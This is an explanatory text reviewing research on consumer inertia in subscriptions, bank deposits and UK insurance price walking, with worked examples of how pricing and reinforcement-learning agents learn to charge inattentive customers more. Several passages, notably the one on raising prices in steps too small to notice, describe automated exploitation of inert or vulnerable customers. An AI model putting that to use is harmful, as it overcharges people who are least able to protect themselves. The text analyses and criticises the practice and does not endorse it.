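A firm can also influence how attentive its customers are. Nguyen (2025), in *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer*, models a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. People who want to cancel can make an effort to remember, but the effort is tiring, and more so when the deadline is far away. The chance that they remember is

q = 1/(1 + e^(−τP)), with τ = τ₀/(1 + βT)

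where P is the renewal price, T is the length of the trial, τ₀ is how easily a person remembers an immediate task and β is how quickly that ability fades. People try harder when more money is at stake and less when the trial is long. With the values from one of Nguyen's simulations (τ₀ = 1, β = 0.2) and a price of 8, about 3% of those who want to cancel forget after a trial of 7 periods, 24% after 30 periods and 35% after 60. The share never exceeds half, because the model treats a person who makes no effort as if she had tossed a coin.

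Customers in Nguyen's model know that they may forget to cancel, so a longer trial makes the offer less attractive to them, and the firm's best trial length is finite. If they signed up regardless, the firm would make the trial as long as possible. When customers' initial attention is good enough, longer trials also go with higher renewal prices, because the firm gains more from raising the price when it expects more people to forget. Making cancellation easier leads the firm to shorten the trial.

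The model explains why firms offer month-long trials of services that people could judge in a few days. Its account of who signs up is less convincing. In the model, customers know from the start what the service is worth to them and get no value from the trial itself, so a person who expects to cancel has no reason to join. Nguyen avoids this problem by requiring only that the offer benefit customers on average.

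### What inertia earns ten subscription services

A customer who never reconsiders leaves no record of what she would have chosen. Einav and colleagues got around this by studying subscribers whose payment cards expired or were lost, because many of them then have to choose. The subscription service usually needs the new card's details, so doing nothing now ends the subscription instead of continuing it as before.

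One study used records from a large American card network to follow 635,021 subscriptions to ten services, including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. All the subscribers got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. In an ordinary month, the share of original subscribers who were still paying fell by two percentage points on average. Around a card replacement, it fell by eight points a month for two months. The drop appears spread over two months because the data did not show exactly when each new card arrived.

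People are unlikely to have simply moved their subscriptions to another card. If they had, their other spending should have moved too, but Einav and colleagues found that the number of grocery and petrol purchases on the account returned almost exactly to its earlier level.

Einav and colleagues then fitted two models to each service. In both, the service's value to a subscriber drifts from month to month. In the inattention model, she reconsiders her subscription with probability λ in an ordinary month and always when her card changes. In the switching-cost model, she reconsiders every month but must make some effort to cancel, or to renew when her card changes. They used each model to simulate ten years of payments with and without inertia.

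| Service | Monthly chance of reconsidering | Months subscribed | Months if fully attentive | Extra revenue, inattention model | Extra revenue, switching-cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% | 17% |
| E | 13% | 41.9 | 20.3 | 40% | 56% |
| A | 11% | 37.0 | 13.7 | 110% | 149% |
| I | 4.5% | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% | 213% |
| B | 18% | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% | 259% |
| Mean of all ten | 18% | 34.0 | 13.2 | 87% | 120% |

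The months in the table come from the inattention model and cover only people who would eventually cancel if they were fully attentive. On average, inertia roughly doubles revenue in both models. Service B gains the most, even though its subscribers are no less attentive than average. Its new subscribers value it at barely more than its price, so most would leave within a few months if they thought about it. The value of inertia to a firm therefore depends on both how soon people stop wanting the product and how rarely they reconsider.

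Firms gained more from customers who may have been less able to protect themselves. About 1.4% of the cardholders had used their card to borrow cash. This is an expensive form of credit, and Einav and colleagues treat its use as a sign of low financial sophistication. These people were less attentive than other cardholders, and the ratio of revenue with inertia to revenue without it was on average 75% larger for them. The demographics of the areas where people shopped made no meaningful difference.

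Einav and colleagues also simulated a rule that would end a subscription every six months unless the customer chose to renew it. The rule removed 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48% in the switching-cost model. Its merits depend on which model is right. If people stay because cancelling is a nuisance, having to renew would also be a nuisance for those who want to keep the service. Einav and colleagues mention the alternative of requiring active renewal only for accounts unused for some time.

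The doubling may be too high. The simulations treat everyone who cancels as lost for good, but about a fifth of those who stopped paying for two months came back within the 25 months of data. They also hold prices and the number of sign-ups fixed. If people realise that they may get stuck, some will never subscribe. In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study, Strulov-Shlain argues that this could even reverse the effect on revenue.

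### Readers who foresaw their own inertia

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports an experiment with about 1.4 million non-subscribers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper in 2018. Each was randomly offered a trial that would either renew or end automatically. The trial lasted two or four weeks and was free or cost €0.99. Anyone who stayed after the trial paid €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that.

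During the trial period, 35% fewer people took out any subscription when the offer renewed automatically than when it ended by itself. If readers had ignored their future inertia, both offers would have been equally popular. Very few people subscribed in either case. Among those offered four free weeks, 671 of 180,824 subscribed during the trial when it ended by itself, compared with 469 of 182,079 when it renewed. Automatic renewal put off about as many people as a €4 increase in the price of the trial would have.

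Readers who accepted automatic renewal were very inert. In the first months after the trial, people offered it spent 20% to 38% more days as subscribers than people who were not, even though fewer of them had signed up. Miller and colleagues compared people who were still subscribed in the fortnight after a two-week trial that cost €0.99. Half of those on the renewing contract did not visit the site, and the renewing group as a whole viewed 62% fewer pages than people who had chosen to renew. This comparison covers only 160 readers.

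The extra subscriptions gradually disappeared, and after a year the group offered automatic cancellation had more subscriptions. Over the full 20 months or so, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23%. The average reader brought in 29 cents, and revenue stayed about 2.5 cents per reader higher with automatic renewal, although the difference was no longer statistically significant by the sixteenth month. Miller and colleagues conclude that automatic cancellation may be better for the newspaper in the long run. That would depend on how much the newspaper gains from having more readers, for instance through advertising.

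They also estimate how many people foresee their inertia. In their main model, 46% of readers are inert, with an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. Only about 8% of the inert readers are naive, meaning that they don't foresee their inertia, though the figure is as high as 17% when the sample is chosen in other ways. The model treats everyone as either fully sophisticated or fully naive, so it leaves out readers who know they forget things but underestimate how often.

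Dislike of the offer could also explain why fewer people accepted automatic renewal. Miller and colleagues found some sign of this. The renewing offer put off some likely heavy readers long after the trial, when both groups faced the same contracts. The researchers include this dislike in their model but estimate it at only about 3 cents a month.

Einav and colleagues' estimates are compatible with these findings, because they come from people who had already subscribed. In the newspaper experiment, many inert readers who were aware of their inertia avoided the offer that renewed automatically, and naive readers were up to five times as common among those who accepted it as among readers in general. A firm that learns only from its subscribers might conclude that automatic renewal was a great success, because it would see that they seldom cancel and would have no record of the readers the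 offer had put off.

Which contract a reader should be offered also depends on what the firm wants to maximise. Miller and colleagues used readers' browsing before the offer to simulate policies that chose a contract for each reader. The policy that maximised revenue gave automatic renewal to a large majority, while the one that maximised the number of subscribers gave it to a small minority. Both policies relied mainly on how much a reader was likely to value the newspaper, and predicted naivety added little.

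### Sleepy bank deposits

Bank customers can be inert for much longer. *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits* (Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 million accounts at 89 American banks and credit unions. New accounts made up only 5–15% of the total each year, and fewer than a fifth of closures happened because the customer had found better terms. Most of the others happened because the customer had moved house, died or stopped using the account.

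In their model, a depositor is either awake and compares banks, or asleep and stays with her current bank. They estimate that about 94% are asleep in any year. Banks therefore have to choose between investing and harvesting, as in the previous section, and in this market harvesting outweighs investing. Banks keep an average margin of 0.68% of deposits a year, compared with 0.32% if everyone were awake. On $10,000 of savings, that is $68 a year instead of $32.

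Depositors' inattention accounts for 58% of the value of the average bank's deposit business. Banks with poor service or high costs depend on it most, because it lets them keep their margins without quickly losing many customers. It also raises margins in places with many competing banks, where a regulator who only counted competitors would expect low margins.

People respond slightly when they have more to gain. *Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, reports that a one-point rise in short-term interest rates reduces the share who are asleep by 0.4 percentage points. Banks can profit from those who stay asleep. Egan and colleagues put the average margin at 1.27% in 2023, after interest rates had risen above 5%.

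Inertia also has a social benefit in banking that has no equivalent in unused subscriptions, because depositors who stay put make a bank's funding more stable. The study estimates that without such depositors, the three largest American deposit-taking banks would be about ten percentage points more likely to default in normal times.

### Telling inertia from taste

All these estimates depend on separating people who are inert from people who like what they have. Suppose that 80% of a firm's customers renew every year. This could happen because all of them reconsider and 80% find the product worth buying, or because nobody wants it and 80% fail to think about it. The renewal records would look the same in both cases. But if the firm changed the default so that customers had to act to stay, 80% would stay in the first case and nobody in the second.

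A card replacement changes the default in this way, so the jump in cancellations is good evidence of inertia, but it is much weaker evidence of inattention. Entering new card details takes some trouble, so a person who likes the service only slightly may let it lapse. Einav and colleagues' two models fit about equally well for half of the services, and the inattention model fits slightly better for the rest. They think inattention probably matters more, citing the few studies that compare the two directly, including the Medicare study by Heiss and colleagues, and a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. They call this evidence circumstantial.

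Changing the default can help separate hassle from forgetfulness if researchers also observe how much people want the product. Ericson (2014), in *When Consumers Do Not Make an Active Decision*, points out that the two look alike when contracts renew by default. When contracts don't, a person put off only by hassle will still renew something she values highly, while a forgetful person may lose it. Miller and colleagues assume that no one loses a newspaper subscription this way, because a reader who wants the newspaper will visit the site and see a prompt to renew.

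Their experiment accounts for taste more convincingly than the other studies do. Each reader was randomly assigned an offer, so the two groups had similar tastes to begin with, and lasting differences in how much people like the newspaper cannot explain why the groups' results differed.

Egan and colleagues had no such experiment. They infer how many depositors are paying attention from how many open new accounts, but a depositor who compares banks and decides to stay doesn't open one. They have to use a model to estimate how many people do this, and if the estimate is too low, they overstate how many are inattentive. As a check, they measured how strongly a bank's deposits in a county persist from year to year, using changes in banks' costs to account for branches that are consistently good. The result was similar, though it relies on the same model of how depositors choose.

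Models that separate attention from choice, like that of Heiss and colleagues, usually need one set of events that only prompts people to look and another that only affects what they choose. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) notes that most such models also assume people don't differ in ways the researcher can't observe. This strong assumption fails when someone rarely thinks about her insurance because she is happy with it, since her inattention then comes from her taste.

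## How a learning system finds the customers who will not leave

A firm's agent can learn to charge inert users more without any theory of why they stay. It needs only records of past renewals at different prices and an objective that rewards profit.

### The pricing loop

Suppose an insurer spends £100 a year on each customer and adds a margin, m, to get the price. For every past renewal, it has recorded what it knew about the customer, the margin it charged and whether she stayed. The software uses these records to fit a model of r(m), the probability that a customer stays at margin m. It then finds the margin that gives the highest expected profit, m × r(m), and the insurer sends out its renewal notices. A few weeks later, when the insurer knows who has stayed, the software adds these results to the records and fits the model again before the next round of notices.

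The best margin follows from weighing a small increase. If the insurer adds £1 to the margin, it earns £1 more from everyone who stays, which comes to r per customer on average. But a few more customers leave, and the insurer loses m on each of them. If r′ is the slope of r, which is negative because higher prices drive people away, the loss per customer is m × (−r′). Profit is highest where the gain equals the loss:

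m = r/(−r′)

Now suppose that half of the customers are attentive and half are inert, with these chances of staying:

attentive users: r(m) = 1 − m/40

inert users: r(m) = 1 − m/80

For attentive users the rule gives m = 40 − m, so the best margin is £20. For inert users it gives m = 80 − m, so the best margin is £40. If the insurer has to charge everyone the same price, the average chance of staying is 1 − 3m/160 and the best margin is £26.67.

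| | Price for attentive users | Price for inert users | Attentive users who stay | Inert users who stay | Average profit per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | £126.67 | £126.67 | 33% | 67% | £13.33 |
| Separate prices | £120 | £140 | 50% | 50% | £15.00 |

Separate prices raise the insurer's profit by an eighth. Attentive users pay £6.67 less than they would under a single price, and inert users pay £13.33 more. Half of each group renews at the separate prices, so a manager who watched only renewal rates would not see that the insurer treats the groups differently.

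To set a customer's price, the agent needs to know how much a price rise would change her chance of staying, as well as the chance itself. Suppose some of the inert users may have to move abroad, which halves their chance of staying at every price. Both r and its slope halve, so the best price for them is still £140. *Guardrailed Elasticity Pricing* (Sapru, 2025) describes a system for subscription firms that estimates each customer's risk of leaving and the response to price. It directs price changes at people who are willing to pay more, within a limit on how many customers the firm is prepared to lose.

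Old records can mislead such a system. If staff used to give discounts to customers who called to cancel, many of those customers will have left anyway, so the records will link low prices with frequent departures. A model fitted to these records could wrongly imply that discounts drive customers away. The usual remedy is to set some prices at random, so that the price a customer gets doesn't depend on whether she already plans to leave.

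### Stand-ins for inertia

The insurer's records don't show inertia directly, but tenure, automatic payment or unopened emails can stand in for it. Suppose that 80% of the inert users in the example pay by direct debit, compared with 20% of the attentive ones. The most profitable prices are then £133.33 for those who pay by direct debit and £122.22 for everyone else. The insurer earns an average of £13.89 per user, so using this one crude clue achieves a third of the possible gain from separate prices. But one in five direct debit payers is attentive, and the insurer quotes them £13.33 more than it would if it could see how attentive they were.

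Tenure can become a stand-in for inertia even if nobody grows more inert with time. Suppose the insurer charges everyone £126.67 in the first year. Two-thirds of the inert users stay but only a third of the attentive ones, so inert users now outnumber attentive ones by two to one. The best single price for those who remain is £130. After another renewal the ratio is five to one and the best price is £134.29. The price rises at each renewal because attentive users leave at a higher rate than inert ones.

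Deleting one of these columns from the data may achieve little, because firms often have many others that carry some of the same information. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, worked with the *Boston Globe* to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. The newspaper's records included complaints, changes of billing address, the articles each person read and the date their payment card would expire. Einav and colleagues saw many subscriptions lapse when people's cards changed, so that date is useful to a firm.

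A firm can also let customers sort themselves. In its first experiment, in August 2018, the *Boston Globe* applied the discount automatically. In its second, in July 2019, subscribers had to click a button at the bottom of an email to claim their offer. Anyone who ignored the email kept paying the full price, and the newspaper didn't need to predict who that would be.

### Customers marked "do not disturb"

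A firm's agent may also choose whether to contact a customer before she renews, and for some customers the most profitable choice is silence. Marketers study this choice with uplift models. Uplift is the change in a user's behaviour caused by an action, compared with leaving them alone. For a customer with characteristics x, the uplift of a phone call is

u(x) = chance of staying if called − chance of staying if not called

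A firm cannot observe what the same customer does both with and without a call, so it calls a random group of customers and leaves another group alone. It can then fit a separate model to each group and subtract one model's prediction from the other's.

*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Kadıoğlu and Michalský, 2024) describes the four types of customer that marketers usually distinguish. "Sure things" stay whether or not the firm contacts them, and "lost causes" leave either way. "Persuadables" stay only if the firm contacts them, and "do-not-disturbs" leave only if it contacts them.

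An experiment at a large North American insurer suggests why the last group matters. Over three months, the insurer randomly chose home insurance customers to receive a courtesy call before renewal, in which an adviser reviewed their cover and answered questions. Belbahri, Murua and colleagues report in *Qini-Based Uplift Regression* (2019) that 96.5% of the 18,672 customers in the calling group renewed, compared with 96.9% of the 2,325 whom the insurer left alone. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

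But an average close to zero can hide large effects in both directions. In the group without calls, about 31 customers in every 1,000 cancelled. Suppose that calling 1,000 people would keep 20 of those 31 but lose 24 others who would otherwise have renewed. Cancellations would rise to 35 per 1,000, which matches the result. If the insurer could identify those 24 and not call them, cancellations would fall to 11. The experiment can't show that this happened, but Belbahri and colleagues suggest that a call could prompt some people to look for a better rate.

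Stronger evidence comes from telephone customers. Yang and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Ascarza and co-authors, in which a telecommunications company tried to keep customers by contacting them before they showed any sign of leaving. The campaign increased the number who left. Ascarza and co-authors argued that it had reduced customers' inertia about changing plans and drawn their attention to their past usage.

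But do-not-disturb customers aren't always inert. In *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025), Sapru reports on a subscription service that tested retention messages on a random group of customers. Those who reacted badly, perhaps because they found the messages intrusive, were the customers the firm already rated very unlikely to stay. The best uplift model selected only 6.47% of customers to contact. One method estimated retention at 95.8% under this policy and 92.4% under the firm's existing rule, but another estimated 93.4% and 93.0%.

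An uplift score doesn't show why a customer would leave if contacted. She may dislike sales calls, in which case leaving her alone is considerate. Or she may be overpaying and would notice if prompted to check, so the firm profits from not contacting her. If the firm contacts customers to offer a discount or to check that their policy still suits them, she also misses the discount or review that others get.

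### Pricing over a customer's lifetime

The pricing loop described so far maximises profit from a single renewal. A firm that wants the most profitable series of prices can use reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose actions that bring the highest total reward over time. The state is what the firm currently knows about a customer, such as her tenure and current price. The action is the next price, discount or message. The reward is the profit or revenue that follows. The customer then moves to a new state, which may be that she has left for good.

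The value of taking action a in state s is Q(s, a). If the firm acts as profitably as it can from then on, this value satisfies the Bellman equation, which *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies to pricing:

Q(s, a) = average of [R + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, δ is the weight on the future, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next time. A price is therefore worth what it earns today plus the most the firm can earn from the customer afterwards, weighted by δ.

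A common method called Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each result, the software updates its estimate as follows:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − η) × old Q(s, a) + η × [R + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

where η sets how far one result moves the estimate. The method doesn't require a theory of how customers decide, because it works directly from the rewards and states that follow each action. When there are too many possible states to list, a neural network can estimate Q instead of a table.

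Looking further ahead can restrain harvesting. Return to the insurer, and let V be the value of a customer just before a renewal, counting all later years. If she stays, the insurer earns m now and still has a customer worth V next year. It therefore maximises r(m) × (m + δV), and the pricing rule becomes

m = r/(−r′) − δV

The insurer subtracts what it would lose in later years if she left. If it values a pound next year at about 89p today, the best prices are as follows.

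| | Maximising profit from one renewal | Maximising profit from the whole relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive users | £120 | £110 |
| Inert users | £140 | £120 |

Three-quarters of each group now renew, instead of half. Both groups pay less and the gap between them halves, but inert users still pay more.

A long horizon can also improve the timing of harvesting. Suppose a customer has two renewals left and will be attentive at the first but inert at the second. If both years count equally, the insurer will charge her £140 at the second renewal and expect to earn £20. That prospect makes her worth more to keep at the first renewal, so the best price then is £110 instead of £120. The insurer expects to earn £22.50 from her over the two years, compared with £20 if it had set each price separately, at £120 and £140.

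In the simulations for *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Targeting*, an agent that planned a series of promotions earned 26.75% more in the long run than methods without deep reinforcement learning. But giving too much weight to future revenue could reduce what the firm earned.

### What learned promotion policies have found

Some of the largest tests of learned policies involve coupons, but coupons are a poor place to look for the exploitation of inattentive customers. Unlike an insurer, which is paid again when a policyholder does nothing at renewal, a retailer loses sales when shoppers are inattentive.

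Liu (2023), in *Dynamic Coupon Targeting Using Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for Taobao Live, a Chinese platform where hosts sell goods over live video. The policy chose among 25 types of coupon, which differed in discount size and minimum spend. Its training data covered about a million active consumers over three months of 2019, when the platform gave out coupons at random.

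In January 2020 Liu tested the policy on the same consumers for two weeks. Those who got its coupons brought in 60% more revenue than those who got random ones, compared with 39% more for a policy based on an explicit model of how shoppers decide. Random coupons are easy to beat, but estimates from the earlier data suggested that policies that treated each coupon in isolation would gain at most 28%.

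Liu also tested whether buying once makes people more likely to buy again, a form of inertia, and found no such effect. Among consumers who received large discounts twice in a row, about 11% bought the second time whether or not they had bought the first. Their memory of earlier discounts did matter. Of the people offered a medium discount, 9.8% used it if their previous discount had been small, compared with 7.9% if it had been large.

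The policy started people on small discounts and offered larger ones as they kept coming back, raising them faster for low spenders. Returning customers got better deals than new ones, which is the opposite of a loyalty penalty. The experiment therefore shows that the policy responded to price sensitivity and to customers' memory of past prices, but gives no evidence that it exploited inertia. Liu warns that loyalty could matter more over a longer period.

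In *Simulation-Based Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalized Retail Promotions* (2024), Xia, Narayanamoorthy and colleagues tested several learning methods on simulated shoppers. They generated purchase histories for 100,000 customers, trained agents on about a year of random coupons and then let the agents choose the coupons. The best three agents earned 26% more revenue than random coupons did, and about an eighth more than giving no coupons at all, which was the best of the policies that treated every customer alike. Another agent did slightly worse than random.

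The agents saw only summaries of past purchases and marketing, not how sensitive each shopper was to price. Yet two of the successful agents mostly gave 50% off to the price-sensitive half of customers and no discount to the other half. They made many mistakes, and one offered 50% off to the less sensitive group almost a tenth of the time. This shows that an agent can act on a trait that its data doesn't directly record. The simulated shoppers also had a habit of returning to the shop, but Xia and colleagues didn't divide customers by the strength of that habit, so their results don't show whether the agents exploited it.

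The largest of these experiments took place at an American home décor retailer with over 20 million customers. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, built software that chose which coupon to email each customer every day, from 10% to 20% off. Their model of the chance that a customer buys has two parts:

q(x, v) = σ(α(x) + (v − 0.15) × β(x))

Here v is the discount, α(x) reflects how likely she is to buy with a 15% coupon, β(x) measures how strongly she responds to a larger or smaller discount, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the retailer has no limit on its discounts, the software picks the coupon that maximises (1 − v) × q(x, v), the expected revenue for each pound of the full price.

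Suppose that 10,000 emails to one kind of customer bring in 20 orders with a 12% coupon and 21 with a 20% coupon. If each order is worth £100 before the discount, the smaller coupon earns £1,760 and the larger one £1,680. If another kind of customer places 5 orders with the smaller coupon and 8 with the larger one, the smaller coupon earns £440 and the larger one £640. A system that maximises these earnings will therefore send the smaller coupon to the first group, even though that group buys more.

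In a randomised test in May and June 2024, Baek and colleagues compared the software with the retailer's older method, which grouped customers mostly by tenure and average spending. Over 11 days, the new software raised revenue by 4.5% and profit by 5.6% on the same promotional budget. The retailer sent only 11.6% more of the 12% coupons than before, but revenue from them tripled, which suggests the coupons went to people who would have bought anyway.

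Such people may simply want the furniture, so this is evidence that the software targets sensitivity to discounts rather than inertia. The software also tended to give the best coupons to people who opened the most emails. That is closer to targeting attention, but a customer who never opens the emails never sees the coupon and loses little if it is small. Targeting customers by how often they open emails would do more harm in a subscription business, where someone who ignores the firm's emails pays whatever the renewal price is.

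### Learning algorithms in competition

A rival could try to win over the customers an agent overcharges, but few researchers have simulated learning algorithms that compete for users with switching costs. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, the Q-learning studies of collusion limit the state to the current price. An agent that sees only the current price can't learn to treat an old customer differently from a new one.

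A pricing contest in 2017 came somewhat closer. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (van de Geer, den Boer and colleagues, 2018) describes how eight algorithms competed in 5,000 simulations, in markets that mixed loyal customers with others who compared prices. Each algorithm received data only on its own sales and its rivals' prices. It set one price for everybody, so it could not charge loyal customers more. The algorithms that earned the most revenue relied heavily on price-sensitive customers, which made them vulnerable when competition increased. Some of the others earned revenue from a wider range of customers and attracted more of the loyal ones.

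Learning algorithms may not turn every obstacle to shopping around into higher prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulated sellers that used Q-learning to set both prices and advertising bids. When consumers found it hard to search, the algorithms often settled on prices below the competitive level, because they learned to bid less for advertising, which lowered their costs. This result doesn't carry over to customers who already have a seller, because the difficulty of searching affects people before they choose one.

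### Where the loop goes wrong

A firm's agent can only guess at the effect of prices it has never tried. Suppose the insurer has charged its inert users margins of £15 and £25, and found that 81% and 69% of them stayed. An agent that fits a straight line to those results would arrive at the £140 price in the example, which nobody has ever paid. If all these customers would leave at any price above £130, the insurer would earn nothing from them at £140, when it could have earned an average of £18.75 per customer at £130.

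Liu explains that Q-learning from old records is prone to this error because its estimates for unfamiliar actions can be very poor, and the software picks whichever action has the highest estimate. Liu's policy avoided the worst errors by choosing only coupons that were reasonably common in similar situations in the data. A similar restriction in insurance would limit the agent to the range of prices that old customers have already faced. This would prevent sudden extreme prices but preserve any overcharging already in the records.

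Too little experimentation can also leave an agent stuck at a high price. Firms observe only how customers respond to the price they charge, so Q-learning updates only the estimate for that price. Chica and colleagues use this fact in a proof about competing sellers. Once the sellers' algorithms settle on a high price and stop experimenting, the estimates for all other prices stop changing, and the high price keeps the best estimate as long as its profits hold up. An insurer's agent could similarly fail to discover that a lower renewal price would keep enough customers to pay for itself.

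But experiments cost money. Van de Geer and colleagues found that too much experimentation significantly reduced an algorithm's performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how a pricing system for Tmall, a Chinese shopping site, dealt with this problem.

The designers first trained the system on prices set by specialists and older rules because, according to the 2026 survey, learning from scratch on real customers would have lost money.

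A different problem is that an agent learning from the first few weeks will tend to overestimate how much its inert users will put up with. A higher renewal price brings in money at once, while the departures it causes may come much later. Short measurement windows are used both in Baek and colleagues' software, which maximises the next day's revenue, and in Sapru's retention experiment, which counted who was still subscribed after one month.

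Yang and colleagues tried to solve this for the *Boston Globe* without waiting years for results. They used older records to learn how subscribers' payments and reading over six months related to their long-term revenue, then predicted the long-term revenue of people in the first experiment. The discount policy based on these predictions performed about as well as one based on actual long-term revenue, and better than one based on short-term results. The researchers estimate that their approach gained the newspaper $4–5 million over three years.

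The method works if the first six months capture all the ways an offer affects later revenue. That is plausible for an eight-week discount. It is less plausible for a price rise that a subscriber overlooks until her card expires in the tenth month, because her behaviour in the first six months would look the same as if the price had never changed.

Finally, a large price rise can prompt customers to reconsider whether to stay. The chance that a customer stays then depends on last year's price as well as this year's, and a model that includes only the current price will not distinguish a customer who reached £150 gradually from one whose price jumped there from £120.

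Suppose that an inert user pays £120 for cover that costs £100, and that she doesn't notice increases of up to £10 a year. A larger increase makes her compare prices, and there is then a 50% chance that she leaves. If she stays, she will pay up to £170. An agent that maximises this year's profit will raise her price to £170, because that earns an average of £35 (half of £70), while a £10 increase earns only £30. Over four years, the jump earns an average of £140, but adding £10 each year earns £180. An agent with a four-year horizon and last year's price in its state could learn to raise the price in steps too small for her to notice.

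## The insurance case: loyal customers, pricing models and a ban

For years, British home and motor insurers raised prices in small steps, a practice known as price walking. An insurer must notify customers of any price change, and the notice can prompt them to leave. Insurers therefore prefer to "let sleeping dogs lie", according to *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021).

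The FCA studied the practice in 2019, using policy records from 24 insurers and intermediaries for 2014 to 2018 and surveys of more than 10,000 customers.

### Predicting who would renew

Most of the firms used a retention model to estimate retention probabilities. They also used a conversion model to estimate how likely a person was to accept a first quote at each price, and other models to predict who would buy extras such as legal cover. The firms kept these estimates up to date by continually testing small price changes.

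A lifetime value model combined the predictions into one figure for what a customer was worth. For example, an insurer might charge £170 in the first year, £220 in the second and £240 in the third for cover that costs £200 a year to provide. It would lose £30 on each new customer in the first year. If a customer has a 90% chance of renewing each time, the expected profit from the two renewals is about £50, so she is worth about £20 overall. If her chance is only 50%, the expected profit from renewals is £20 and the insurer loses £10 overall. The insurer therefore has a reason to target the low first-year price at people it expects to stay.

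Firms fed these pricing models between 50 and about 400 facts about each customer. Some had an obvious link to risk, such as whether a house had a smoke detector. Others included the customer's web browser, the time of day she bought the policy and where she shopped. A few firms treated automatic renewal as a sign that a customer would accept a higher price, and at least one charged these customers higher margins.

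Price walking didn't always need such detail. Insurers knew little about customers whose policies were no longer on sale, so some may have applied the same increase to all of them every year.

Firms told the FCA that they competed hardest for customers with a high expected lifetime value. If they had identified these customers accurately, those who overpaid later would have received the largest discounts at the start. The FCA found little sign of this. Customers who knew little about how insurers set prices, and so were likely to pay more later, paid much the same first-year margins as similar customers who knew more.

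*Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026) did find signs of targeting in motor insurance. As the ban on price walking approached, first-year prices rose most for the kinds of customer who seldom shop around again, which suggests that insurers had been giving them bigger first-year discounts. They included younger drivers, owners of cheaper cars and people out of work because of sickness or disability. The two findings are compatible because an insurer can see a driver's age and car but not how much she knows about pricing.

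### Who paid the high prices

To compare customers with different risks, the FCA calculated a margin for each policy:

margin = (price − expected claims)/price

After allowing for differences such as age, it found that customers who had stayed for more than ten years paid margins 32 percentage points higher than new customers in home insurance, and 25 points higher in motor insurance. For a customer with expected claims of £150, raising the margin by 32 points, from 25% to 57%, raises the price from £200 to about £349.

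Most of the increase came in the first five renewals. The technical annex to the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (2025) repeats a simpler comparison from the regulator's September 2020 final report. For a typical level of risk, new motor customers paid £285 on average, and those who had stayed more than five years paid £370.

The 2019 study classed a price as high if it was at least 50% above the market average for the same risk. About four million home policyholders and two million motor policyholders paid such prices in 2018. At average prices, they would have saved £1.2 billion in total, or about £200 each.

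This figure covers a single year and doesn't subtract the discounts that some of these people had received earlier. It also doesn't measure extra profit. The FCA found no evidence that insurers' profits were excessive, and motor insurers made only about £2 per policy on the insurance itself, although extras and other income raised this to £47. Firms were spending £2.3 billion a year on attracting customers, nearly twice the estimated overpayment. Much of this went on commission and advertising, so customers did not get it all back through low first-year prices.

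Older people were more likely to pay high prices, mainly because they had been with their insurers for longer. But long tenure wasn't the only cause. Among customers paying high prices, about a quarter of those with home insurance and nearly half of those with motor insurance had been with their insurer for less than four years. In combined buildings and contents insurance, people with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes.

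One in three people paying high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability, such as having little money to fall back on. The evidence that vulnerability itself led to higher prices was weaker. None of the four kinds of vulnerability in the survey was consistently more common among people with high margins.

The FCA also tried to find out why people stayed. Survey respondents valued the trouble of searching and switching at about £38 for home insurance and £42 for motor insurance. The average overpayment was £200, about five times as much, so switching costs alone can't easily explain why these customers stayed. Respondents who gave higher estimates did not pay higher margins, though people find such costs hard to estimate.

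Lack of awareness seems to have mattered too, particularly in home insurance. Home customers who knew little about how pricing worked, or how competitive their own deal was, paid margins six percentage points higher than others, compared with a difference of one point in motor insurance. But some people stayed knowingly. Home customers who thought they could get a better deal but didn't want the hassle paid margins 14 points higher than those who believed they already had one of the cheapest deals.

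Complaining often worked, as it did for Ben. Of the customers who tried to negotiate, 60% said they got a lower price for the same cover. None of the renewal documents the FCA reviewed mentioned this possibility.

### Allstate's plan for Maryland

American insurers often keep the details of their retention models out of public filings. An exception is a plan that Allstate, a large car insurer, filed in Maryland in 2013. The Markup, an American news organisation, analysed it with Consumer Reports. The filing gave three prices for each of 92,792 policies: the current price, the price that Allstate's new risk model indicated and the price that Allstate planned to charge next.

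Allstate did not intend to move everyone straight to the indicated price. To help decide how far each price should move, it used retention models that predicted how customers would react to price changes. The models' inputs included how often a customer had renewed, how she paid and her last three price changes.

The Markup first fitted a regression that predicted each planned price from the current and indicated prices. One group of customers stood out because their prices would rise by more than 9.5%. The journalists then used 80% of the policies to train a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree put 99.7% of the remaining policies in the right group.

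| Planned change | Share of policies | Change indicated by the new risk model |
|---|---|---|
| No change, or a cut of up to 0.5% | 52.5% | Median cut of $150 |
| Rise of up to about 5% | 45.5% | Median rise of 21.8% |
| Rise of 9.5% to 20% | 2.0% | Usually a rise of $381 or more |

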